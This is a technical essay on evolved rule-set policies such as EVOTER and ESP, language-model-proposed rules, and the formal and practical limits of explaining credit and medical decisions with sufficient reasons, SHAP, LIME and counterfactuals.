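The rules in an evolved policy come from a search rather than a human author. A rule may be there because it raised the policy's score or only because it didn't lower it. Anyone who wants to treat such a rule as the reason for a decision needs to know how the search works and what it was scoring.

### Searching with a surrogate

EVOTER can score rule sets directly in simple simulated tasks. For patients or borrowers it needs a surrogate, and it uses a scheme called Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription (ESP). *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* sets out ESP as a loop:

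1. Train a predictor on records of past cases, the actions people took and what followed.
2. Evolve prescriptors, using the predictor to score them.
3. Apply the best prescriptor in the real world.
4. Add the new cases and outcomes to the records.
5. Repeat until the outcomes are good enough or stop improving.

To score a candidate in step 2, the program runs it on many recorded cases, passes each case and the candidate's action to the predictor, and averages the predicted outcomes. The predictor can be a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) or another model that learns from labelled examples.

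The original version of ESP evolves the weights of neural networks and keeps their layout fixed. In the standard set-up, the program starts with 100 networks with random weights. In each generation, it carries over the best 10 unchanged and breeds the rest from the top 20. A child takes each weight at random from one of its two parents, and the program then multiplies about one weight in ten by a random number close to 1.

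The same evolutionary loop can evolve rule sets or neural networks. *Effective Reinforcement Learning* suggested evolving rule sets instead of networks for regulated industries, and *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* presents networks and rules as two ways to represent the same policy. To switch from networks to rules, a developer replaces the operations that mix and change weights with ones that mix and change rules.

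In both versions, the surrogate can have false optima, meaning policies that it wrongly rates highly, and a search that maximises the surrogate's score tends to find them. Steps 3 and 4 guard against this, because a real trial exposes the mistake and the next predictor learns from it. They worked well in games and toy problems. In one problem with a single input and a single action, ESP came close to the best policy within 125 real trials, while evolution without a surrogate was still far from it after 1,000. In the video game Flappy Bird, ESP found a perfect policy after about 80,000 plays, while evolution without a surrogate ran about ten times longer and settled on a worse one. The surrogate probably helped by smoothing out erratic scores and making good policies easier to find.

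A bank can't run 80,000 trial policies, because it would have to lend money under each one and wait years to see who defaulted. It would also never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Some applications of ESP therefore omit real-world trials or replace them. *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020), which used ESP to recommend COVID-19 restrictions, omitted them because no decision-maker had adopted the system. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) tested its evolved networks in a hydraulic simulator and retrained the surrogate on the results.

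Shahrzad and colleagues evolved their diabetes rules using a predictor with about 80% accuracy and report no trial on patients. In the hospital records, 78% of patients went home and 60% were not readmitted. According to the predictor, the best evolved policy would achieve both for 99% of patients. Better prescribing may partly explain this implausibly high figure, but the search could also have produced it by exploiting the predictor's errors, and the two explanations can't be distinguished using the predictor alone.

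### What an EVOTER rule can contain

A condition in EVOTER compares two quantities:

$$c_1\, x_i(t-\ell_1)^{p_1} \;<\; c_2\, x_j(t-\ell_2)^{p_2}$$

Here *x* is a feature of the case, such as income, *c* is a coefficient, *p* is an exponent and *ℓ* is a time lag. The right-hand side can also be a constant, and the comparison can be <, ≤, > or ≥. The search can change all of these parts. The rest of the format, including the optional coefficients on actions and the default rule, matches the lending policy.

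Lags let a rule use past values. In a task where EVOTER predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure, the first evolved rule tested the average pressure four minutes earlier and the shape of the readings three minutes earlier. A lender could use a lag to compare a feature with its own history. For example, the condition "income now < 0.8 × income 12 months ago" detects a fall of more than a fifth at any income level.

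EVOTER stores its rules as a flat list, which a program can cut and join more easily than the branching trees of operations that older methods often evolve. Those trees tend to fill up with useless branches, a problem known as bloat, and lists also accumulate useless parts.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a bank scores policies on four applicants, including A and B from the earlier example. As before, the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, so approving an applicant with default probability *p* earns it 1,000 − 7,000*p* dollars on average, while declining earns it nothing.

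| Applicant | Debt-to-income ratio | Years in job | Missed payments | Predicted chance of default | Value of approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 6 | 2 | 30% | −$1,100 |
| B | 0.45 | 6 | 0 | 10% | $300 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 5% | $650 |
| D | 0.35 | 8 | 3 | 25% | −$750 |

The best possible policy approves B and C and earns $950. The search starts with two rule sets, both using the first-match method.

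EVOTER chooses parents by tournament. It draws a few candidates at random, and the best becomes a parent. If there are only two candidates, both become parents. The program ignores any rule in the parents that never matched a case, but here every rule matched at least one. It then picks one of three kinds of crossover at random.

- **Single-point crossover** takes the rules up to some position from one parent and the later rules from the other.
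- **Uniform crossover** goes through the positions one by one and takes each rule from either parent at random.
- **Combine-rules crossover** copies one parent, picks a rule from the other, and adds its conditions to every rule in the copy that has the same action.

The table shows one possible child of each kind, and then a mutation.

| Policy | First rule | Second rule | Default | Approves | Predicted profit |
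|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | Ratio > 0.40: decline | Job ≥ 5 years: approve | Decline | D | −$750 |
| Parent 2 | Missed ≥ 2: decline | Ratio < 0.30: approve | Decline | C | $650 |
| Single-point child | Missed ≥ 2: decline | Job ≥ 5 years: approve | Decline | B | $300 |
| Uniform child | Ratio > 0.40: decline | Ratio < 0.30: approve | Decline | C | $650 |
| Combined child | Ratio > 0.40: decline | Job ≥ 5 years AND ratio < 0.30: approve | Decline | Nobody | $0 |
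| Single-point child after mutation | Missed ≥ 2: decline | Job ≥ 5 years: approve | Approve | B and C | $950 |

None of the three children beats the better parent. The improvement comes from a mutation that changes the single-point child's default from "decline" to "approve" and more than triples its score. Mutations can happen at three levels. Condition-level mutations change a threshold, an operator, a lag or the features compared. Rule-level mutations add, remove or alter a condition, or change the action or its coefficient. Rule-set-level mutations add or delete a whole rule, shuffle the order of the rules or change the default, as in this example. Shahrzad and colleagues found that populations of rule sets varied more during evolution than populations of networks, and they suspect this is because small edits to rules can have large effects.

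A mutation can make a rule impossible to satisfy. For example, if a mutation added "ratio < 0.30" to the rule "IF ratio > 0.40 THEN decline", nobody could meet both conditions. EVOTER removes conditions that it detects as always true or always false. The later version that Kodavanti and colleagues describe discards any mutation that creates a contradiction or a redundancy.

EVOTER also counts how many times each rule's conditions held during scoring. Shahrzad and colleagues used these counts to find the rules they deleted from the 47-rule set, but the counts don't reveal every useless rule. In the winning policy above, the second rule has no effect on decisions, because anyone who reaches it and fails it is approved by default. Applicant B matches it, so its count is above zero and it stays. Someone reading the policy could easily conclude, mistakenly, that B's six years in the job secured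 the loan. Shahrzad and colleagues report that such redundancy is common, and they think it survives because mutations are less likely to break a policy with redundant parts.

The winning policy would also approve an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.90 and no job, because none of the four applicants was like that. A real search uses thousands of cases, but some kinds of applicant will still be rare or missing. If a rule applied to only a few cases, that is a useful warning that it has had little testing. In the pruned set of 29 rules for recommending heart-failure treatments, some rules applied to as few as 6 of 300 cases. Even a rule that applied to no cases may be useful, because the next patient might match it.

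### The cart-pole rule

EVOTER's shortest published policy balances a pole on a moving cart. This is a standard test for control methods: at each moment the policy pushes the cart left or right, and it fails if the pole falls or the cart goes too far. The inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Evolution needed no more than five generations to find policies that passed the test, including this one:

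1. IF 0.11 × velocity³ < 0.87 × angle, THEN push left.

Default: push right.

The rule is short because it compares two features with each other. Even without the exponent, its boundary is a slanted line through the combinations of velocity and angle. An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a constant, so it can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase. A four-level tree that Shahrzad and colleagues fitted to the straight-line version still got parts of the boundary wrong.

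In lending, the rule "Debt > 0.40 × income" likewise compares two features in a single condition. With separate tests on debt and income, a lender would need one rule for people earning under $20,000, another for those earning under $30,000, and so on. Lenders avoid this by calculating the debt-to-income ratio beforehand, but someone must already know which ratio matters. EVOTER can discover such comparisons without being given the ratio.

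A layperson can do the arithmetic in the cart-pole rule but will struggle to explain what it means. If velocity is in metres per second and angle is in radians, the rule switches direction at about 0.9 degrees when the cart moves at 0.5 metres per second, and at about 7.2 degrees when it moves at 1 metre per second. Velocity cubed has no everyday meaning, and nothing in the rule shows why a cube should work better than a square.

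It's even hard to check whether the rule pushes the cart in the right direction. SharpNEAT's *cart pole equations* uses the common convention that a positive angle means the pole leans right, and in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used version of the task, the two actions push the cart left and right. Under these conventions, if the cart is standing still and the pole leans right, the rule pushes the cart left, which makes the lean worse. The equations on docs.rs, which match Gymnasium's, show that a push to the right corrects it. Shahrzad and colleagues presumably used a different sign or label, since their policy passed the test, but a reader can't tell that from the rule. A lending rule would have the same problem if nobody recorded whether "payment status = 1" meant paid or missed.

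They also evolved a cart-pole policy with ESP, using a predictor trained on 100 examples, and got almost the same rule with slightly different coefficients: push right if 0.16 × velocity³ > 0.89 × angle, otherwise push left. This is good evidence that searching with a surrogate can lead to the same answer as searching on the real task, at least when the task is this simple. Nobody can make the same comparison for borrowers, because the search can't be run directly on them.

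### Several goals and the Pareto front

Banks and hospitals usually have more than one goal. In the diabetes task, fewer readmissions and better discharge outcomes can conflict, because a patient sent home too early may come back. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other candidate dominates. Switching from one policy on the front to another can improve results on one goal only by worsening them on another.

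Conciseness can be one of the goals. Kodavanti and colleagues measure it by adding up the conditions in all the rules. In the lending example, the winning policy earns $950 with two conditions. Without its useless second rule, it would earn the same with one, so the shorter version dominates. The conciseness goal therefore favors deleting the rule that the counter missed. But "decline everyone" is also on the front, because it earns $0 with no conditions, and the only other policy without conditions, "approve everyone", loses $900. A person still has to choose a policy from the front and decide how much profit or health to give up for a shorter one.

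Kodavanti and colleagues search for the front with NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm. It ranks highest the policies that no other policy dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. Within each group, it ranks policies higher the more they differ from their neighbours, so that the search doesn't settle on a single level of complexity.

On heart-disease records, EVOTER's most accurate rule sets averaged between 61 and 129 conditions when accuracy was the only goal, depending on how the researchers split the data. Adding conciseness as a second goal cut the averages to between 5 and 11. Accuracy on typical patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and accuracy on patients with unusual values rose slightly. Most of the conditions in the longer sets therefore added little to accuracy, and evolved rules can be much shorter than the early examples suggest.

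Counting conditions is a crude measure of readability, though. "Missed payments ≥ 2" counts as one condition, and so does the cart-pole comparison, which has a cubed term and two coefficients. Minimising the count therefore rewards rules that pack more into each condition.

### Faster search with graphics processors

Scoring takes most of the computing time because every rule set has to run on every case in every generation. The blood-pressure task ran on 1,000 computers for several days. *GPU-Accelerated Rule Evaluation and Evolution* (Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2024) describes AERL, an extension of EVOTER that moves scoring to graphics processors, the chips also used to train neural networks.

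AERL writes each condition as a row of numbers, with a weight for each feature, plus a threshold. For example, the condition "fractal dimension error > 0.38 × worst compactness" in a tumour-classification rule has a weight of 1 for fractal dimension error, −0.38 for worst compactness and 0 for every other feature, with a threshold of 0. A processor can then check many conditions at once by multiplying matrices. In ten runs on breast-cancer data, this made scoring at least five times faster without changing the results. AERL doesn't yet support lags, exponents or categories such as marital status.

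The same format lets AERL tune rules by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. A normal condition is either true or false, so a tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing and doesn't show which way to move it. During tuning, AERL replaces the abrupt change between true and false with a smooth curve, which shows the direction that would improve the score. Evolution then only has to find which features to combine, while gradient descent finds the numbers. This made evolution significantly faster in the tests.

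Shahrzad and Miikkulainen used gradient descent to tune a random, unevolved set of two rules, raising its accuracy from 21.05% to 92.40%. They say that tuning leaves the logical structure intact, and each rule does keep the same number of conditions on the same features, but the meaning of the rules changed a lot. The condition on fractal dimension error became "−fractal dimension error > −7275.88 × worst compactness". The coefficient is so large that the error hardly matters, and the condition amounts to checking whether compactness is above zero. The test "perimeter error > 0.43" became "−perimeter error > −0.98", which reverses its direction. A doctor who had approved the original rules would have to review them again. Gradient descent therefore makes rules somewhat unreadable, as networks are, unless somebody limits the coefficients or simplifies the result afterwards.

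In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) evolve rules and train a network together. The network turns images into true-or-false facts, and the rules draw a conclusion from them. Each generation can add a rule that overrides the earlier ones. In 150 runs that began with no rules, the median system came close to 100% correct answers on policies hidden from it. It needed far more computation than an ordinary network with similar accuracy. A hospital might use such a hybrid for scans, where individual pixels are useless as rule conditions, but people still couldn't read how the network turns a scan into facts.

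### Language models that propose the rules

EVOTER mutates rules without regard to what the features mean. One of its heart-failure rules compares a patient's blood sodium with whether the patient smokes, a comparison a doctor would be unlikely to make. Since 2025, several groups have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to propose more sensible changes.

Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar (2025), in *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution*, do this for decision trees. For crossover, they give the language model several parent trees with their scores, a description of the data and a target score:

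$$f^* = f_{\max} + \alpha\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

The two terms on the right use the best and worst scores among the parents. If these are 0.74 and 0.70 and α is 0.5, the model has to write a tree that would score 0.76. For mutation, the program favours trees to which the model assigns a low probability, so that the search keeps exploring. An ordinary program still scores every tree on the data, so a bad suggestion takes up time but doesn't survive. In the paper's tests, the method found good trees with less searching than conventional evolution and outperformed the other tree-building methods.

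Performance seems to depend heavily on the information given to the language model. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), three methods evolved short programs to land a simulated spacecraft, each with about 45 calls to a language model. The method that gave the model statistics and descriptions of failed landings reached an average reward of 66.6, while the other two reached 9.1 and 6.2. A neural network with about 10,000 parameters had a higher average reward than the best evolved program but landed successfully less often.

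*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) applies the idea to credit. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions about a borrower and answers them for each case, and a simple weighted formula turns the answers into a prediction. The program then shows the model which questions helped and which borrowers were misclassified, and the model rewrites the weaker questions. On home-equity loan data, the evolved questions gave 69.0% accuracy. When the model judged borrowers directly, accuracy was 50.7%, because it labelled most of them as risky. The first draft of the questions had already reached 65.3%, and scores varied between test splits by more than this 3.7-point gain, so it is uncertain how much evolution contributed. The formula is readable, but it depends on the language model answering the questions correctly. A lender would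 do better to use ordinary code for a question like "at least one trade more than 60 days overdue?"

Some of these methods are only loosely evolutionary. Butler and colleagues keep one set of questions and replace it when a revision scores higher. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, revise a single clinical rule program, using its errors as feedback. They save every valid version, so a hospital could trace when each rule entered the program. EVOTER's random crossovers make such tracing difficult. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) does not use evolution. A language model proposes fraud rules that might catch what an existing detector misses, and a program checks them against data. The bank adds the rules that pass to the detector's score and can remove them later.

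In that system, each proposed rule comes with a written rationale, which evolved rules lack. But a language model can write a plausible rationale for a bad rule, so the rationale alone doesn't justify the rule. Checking the rule against data shows whether it predicts fraud, but not whether the rationale is true or the rule is fair to the customers it flags.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, evolve populations of hospital management policies by having a language model edit their code. They exclude neural networks so that auditors can check every line. Their simulator includes doctors and departments that respond to incentives, for example by billing for a more serious illness than the patient has. When the search maximised profit alone, it found readable policies that encouraged this false billing. When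 the score also included the hospital's reputation and penalties for unsafe or dishonest behaviour, the search found a policy that eliminated false billing, halved the number of rejected patients and kept most of the money.

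## Formal analysis: what counts as the reason for one decision

Applicant E has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.46, two late payments and five years in the current job. The bank uses three rules and a default:

1. IF the debt-to-income ratio is above 0.40, THEN decline (0.5).
2. IF the applicant has at least 2 late payments, THEN decline (0.3).
3. IF the applicant has held the current job for at least 4 years, THEN approve (0.6).

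Default: approve.

All three rules match E, so the outcome again depends on how conflicts between them are resolved. Using the first matching rule leads to a decline, and using the rule with the largest coefficient leads to an approval. Adding the coefficients on each side leads to a decline, because they total 0.8 for declining and 0.6 for approving.

Suppose the bank adds them up. Deleting rule 1 would leave 0.3 for declining against 0.6 for approving, and E would get the loan. Deleting rule 2 would leave 0.5 against 0.6, with the same result. So the refusal depends on both decline rules, even though rule 1 reads as if a high ratio were enough by itself. A reader can't determine the reason for a decision from the text of the rules without also knowing how the policy resolves conflicts. Once the reader knows that, logic can give an exact answer.

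### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. "Minimal" means that dropping any fact from the set would break the guarantee. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, write the guarantee as follows, where *v* is the applicant's data, τ is the policy and *X* is the set of facts:

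$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{j \in X} (x_j = v_j)\ \rightarrow\ \tau(x) = \tau(v)$$

They pair it with the contrastive explanation, a minimal set of facts that could reverse the decision if they changed. For applicant E, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Changes that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first matching rule decides | Decline | The ratio alone, or the late payments alone | The ratio and the late payments together |
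| The largest coefficient decides | Approve | Time in job alone | Time in job alone |
| Coefficients are added up by action | Decline | The ratio and the late payments together | The ratio alone, or the late payments alone |

Under the first-match method, the late payments are a sufficient reason even though the policy stopped at rule 1 before checking them. If E's ratio fell to 0.35, rule 2 would apply and the bank would still decline. A letter that named only the ratio would accurately report the rule that fired, but E could pay off debt for a year, reapply and be refused again.

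Under first-match, either fact is enough to refuse E, so E must fix both, whereas under addition the refusal requires both facts, so E needs to fix only one. A notice that listed "debt-to-income ratio" and "late payments" as the principal reasons would fit both cases, so E could not tell from it whether to fix one or both.

The invented network from the first section would also decline E, with a score of −2.1. The only sufficient reason for this decision is all three facts in the application together. The network would approve E if E had ten years in the job, a clean payment record, or a ratio below 0.25, even if the other two facts stayed the same. Rules can also produce this result if their coefficients are finely balanced.

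### Why readable models still need explaining

People usually explain a decision tree's output by listing the tests along the path that the case followed. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that such paths often include unnecessary tests. For example, a policy might refuse anyone with at least one of twenty warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one after another, so an applicant who has only the last sign follows a path with twenty tests, although that sign alone is enough for refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that some path includes unnecessary tests whatever order the tree checks the signs in, so a better learning algorithm can't remove the problem.

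Redundancy is also common in practice. Researchers design "optimal sparse" trees to be as small and readable as possible, yet in trees from earlier papers on them, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant tests. One path tested five features when two were enough to determine the outcome. On more complex datasets, some trees had paths with over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor reading such a path could focus on symptoms that played no part in the diagnosis.

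For decision trees, a program can remove the facts that a decision didn't depend on. It lets each fact on the path vary in turn and checks whether the case could now reach a different outcome. If it can't, the program drops the fact. The time needed grows only moderately with the size of the tree and was negligible in the experiments.

Sufficient reasons are harder to find for rule lists. To confirm that a set of facts is sufficient, a program must check that no combination of the remaining facts would trigger a rule with a different action. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no method can find a sufficient reason quickly for every rule list unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that this condition, known as P = NP, is false. The problem is just as intractable for unordered rule sets.

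The proof for unordered sets assumes that overlapping rules never conflict, so it doesn't directly cover a policy that adds up coefficients. But such a policy can reproduce any first-match list if each rule has a larger coefficient than all the later rules combined. Explaining a decision made by adding coefficients is therefore at least as hard, in the worst case, as explaining one made by a list.

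The worst case seems to be rare. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained rule lists on 360 samples from 72 datasets, and the lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, to find the explanations. On a laptop, it found every sufficient reason for every case in all 360 samples, within a limit of 30 minutes per sample. Contrastive explanations, which identify what would have to change to get a different decision, tended to be shorter than sufficient reasons. The average sufficient reason had from 1 to 15.8 facts, depending on the dataset, while the average contrastive explanation never exceeded 2.8.

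An evolved rule set with 5 to 11 conditions, such as the concise ones for heart disease, should be easy to analyse this way. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva treated every fact as a category, so analysing EVOTER's comparisons between features would require a solver that can do arithmetic. Shahrzad and colleagues stress that only a few rules apply to each heart-failure case, which leaves a reader less to look at. However, a rule that never fired can still matter to the explanation, as E's late payments show.

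### Comparing trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare kinds of model by how hard such questions are to answer. For a given question, they count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if the answer is provably easier to compute. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. "Fast" below means that computing time grows moderately with the model's size. The other entries name classes of problem for which no known method is fast in every case.

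| Question about one case | Decision trees | One weighted sum with a cut-off | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* facts reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* facts? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases that share these facts get approved? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

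Every question is easier to answer for trees than for networks, which supports the common belief that trees are easier to explain. The question in the third row is hard even for trees because the answer must be the smallest sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues' quick method finds a sufficient reason that can't be shortened, but a different one may be smaller. For networks, this question belongs to a complexity class that researchers believe is harder still. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

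This comparison doesn't include rule sets. On the second question, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that rule lists have no fast general method unless P = NP, which is also true of networks. So the formal case for preferring rules to networks is weaker than the case for preferring trees to networks. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability. It doesn't measure whether a person can understand the answer, and a worst-case result may matter little for a credit model with ten inputs.

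### What SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals compute

Because exact reasons are hard to compute for large networks, developers mostly use post-hoc explanations. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for a case and a reference output, and divides it among the inputs. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

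Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the facts in *S* are known. In words, we reveal the applicant's facts one at a time, note how much each changes the output, and average each fact's effect over every possible order. To compute *v*(*S*), we have to substitute values for the unknown facts. One common choice is a baseline, the values of some reference case.

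The choice of baseline can change how much credit each input gets. For example, the function f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), whichever input changes second produces the whole change in output, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so x₂ gets all the credit.

E's refusal under summed coefficients works exactly like this function. Let x₁ be 1 for a high ratio and x₂ be 1 for at least two late payments, and keep E's five years in the job. The bank refuses only if both are 1. If either is enough to refuse, as under first-match, the function is different but the attributions can be the same:

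| Policy | Baseline | Share for the ratio | Share for the late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts needed to refuse | Low ratio, no late payments | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both facts needed to refuse | High ratio, no late payments | 0 | 1 |
| Either fact enough to refuse | Low ratio, no late payments | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The baseline in the second row is realistic, because American lenders may compare refused applicants with those who only just passed, and someone with a high ratio, a long time in the job and no late payments passes by 0.6 to 0.5. With this baseline, SHAP would attribute none of the refusal to the ratio, although lowering it would get E the loan. The first and last rows match, although E would have to fix one problem under one policy and two under the other.

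Instead of using a fixed baseline, SHAP can fill in the unknown facts with what the known facts make likely. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes this as a choice between being "true to the data" and "true to the model", with no single correct answer. Being true to the data can credit a feature that the model never uses. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) derives the size of the error for a model that uses a feature *B* and ignores a feature *R*:

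$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[g(B) \mid R = r] - E[g(B)]\bigr)$$

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with late payments, who make up 20% of applicants overall and 40% in one postcode. A refused applicant from that postcode gets an attribution of 0.1 for the postcode and 0.7 for the late payments, although changing the postcode would never change the model's output. If late payments were rarer than average in that postcode, the postcode's attribution would be negative. A lender that cited the postcode in its refusal letter would be reporting a factor that its model did not use.

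LIME creates random variations of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting variations close to the case more heavily. The explanation for E depends on how widely the variations range. If they keep the ratio between 0.44 and 0.48 and leave the late payments alone, they all get the same decision and the formula gives no input any weight. If they range widely enough to cross the threshold of 0.40, the formula gives the ratio some weight. Because the variations are random, two runs can also explain the same decision differently, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes in its audit of explanations for credit models.

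A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have produced a different decision. For E and the invented network, "no late payments" is a valid counterfactual, but "one late payment" is not, because it would give a score of −0.1. The EU court suggested such statements for automated decisions. They are exactly true of the model but incomplete.

### What attributions cannot reveal

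The matching rows in the SHAP table illustrate a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method for networks, have both properties.

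Bilodeau and colleagues then imagine a user who sees only the attributions and must decide which of two claims about the model is true, for example whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. They score the user on both kinds of error, and the user must do well on every model that fits either claim. They prove that, for any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the user can't be sure of beating random guessing. This is because completeness makes the attributions depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. Two networks can behave in opposite ways near the applicant and differ elsewhere by just enough to give the same attributions.

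This is a worst-case theorem, and it doesn't apply to models that simply add up their inputs, so SHAP is safe to use on a plain scorecard. A lender may also know more about its network than the theorem assumes. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend the simpler approach of stating the question precisely, then running the model many times on changed inputs.

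Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5 for methods that people treat as interchangeable. It argues that many of these methods calculate different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree, and that only disagreement between methods with the same baseline and other settings would point to a fault. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a lender decide which quantity the law's "principal reasons" refers to.

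Testing the explanations doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tests conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the output changes. With the job history held fixed, one explanation for E's refusal is "the ratio". Under first-match, it passes the keeping test, because a high ratio is enough for refusal, but fails the deleting test, because the late payments would still lead to refusal. Under summed coefficients, the results are reversed.

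Shanklin and colleagues conclude that developers must justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. They apply this to an American bank's proposed procedure, which uses a version of the Shapley value to select the reasons given in its refusal letters. The purpose of the letters supports some of the choices made in designing the procedure but does not settle others.

### Whether an explanation can expose a wrong decision

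So far, we have judged an explanation by whether it matches the policy, but E may care more about whether the policy was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards: E would have repaid the loan, or E's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender uses, was above the lender's cut-off but the model estimated that it was below.

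They argue that counterfactuals and LIME can't establish either. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised E's chance of approval. That conflicts with common sense, so the model is probably inaccurate somewhere near E's case. But the error could be in its estimates for larger loans, and the refusal of E could still be right. The same objection applies to Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Anchors are similar to sufficient reasons, so the objection also applies to explanations taken from a rule set. Knowing that a ratio of 0.46 and two late payments guarantee refusal gives E no evidence that E can repay.

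Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision:

- **Incorrect data.** If one of E's late payments was a bank error, correcting it reverses the refusal under summed coefficients, though not under first-match.
- **Conflicting models.** If another model with equally good support would approve E, the lender has no good ground for preferring the one that refuses.
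- **Overlooked facts.** E may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the policy doesn't take into account.

Readable rules help with incorrect data because E can see which facts to check. With a network, the lender can rerun the corrected application just as easily, but E has to know that something needs correcting. Neither kind of model reveals the overlooked facts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise holds that some errors lie outside the model's logic. It also holds that experts have to justify using the model for everyone it affects through validation and monitoring, and that the details of one decision cannot provide this justification.

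### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that, because post-hoc explanations can be wrong, organisations should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. She reasons that an explanation matching a black box perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong for some people, and nobody can easily tell which. She also argues that a black box usually isn't needed for accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or payment history.

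She supports that denial with an argument about how many good models a problem has. Let *L* be a model's error and *f*\* the best model available. The "Rashomon set", named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that is nearly as good:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

On noisy problems such as predicting default, many different models are often nearly as accurate as the best one, because they all capture the little that can be predicted. The larger and more varied this set of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. A simple model is therefore probable but not guaranteed, and the organisation decides what counts as "nearly as accurate". *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* summarises a decade of credit benchmarks in which ensembles of trees beat regularised logistic regression, a simple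 weighted formula, by a "material but not overwhelming" margin. The ensembles also beat neural networks, so a bank that chose a network for its accuracy might have done better with an ensemble.

Rudin's point that explanations can fail to match the model applies best to methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual or a sufficient reason is a partial statement about the original model, and it can be exactly true, even for a network. An explanation can therefore avoid being misleading without copying the whole model. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find sufficient reasons for large networks.

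Izza and colleagues question the other half of Rudin's argument, that readable models explain themselves. They found redundant paths in optimal sparse trees, including some built with tools that Rudin's own group helped to develop. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a program can reliably remove the redundant tests from a tree in almost no time. Their results show that a tree's paths need a little processing before they can serve as explanations.

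Others reply that trust in a model never depended on understanding its mechanism. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that people are entitled to believe a model because of its record of matching the world, whatever its internal organisation. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol. The argument works well for a model that reads scans, because hospitals can check its results against biopsies. It works less well for a lender, which must explain its refusals but has no track record for them.

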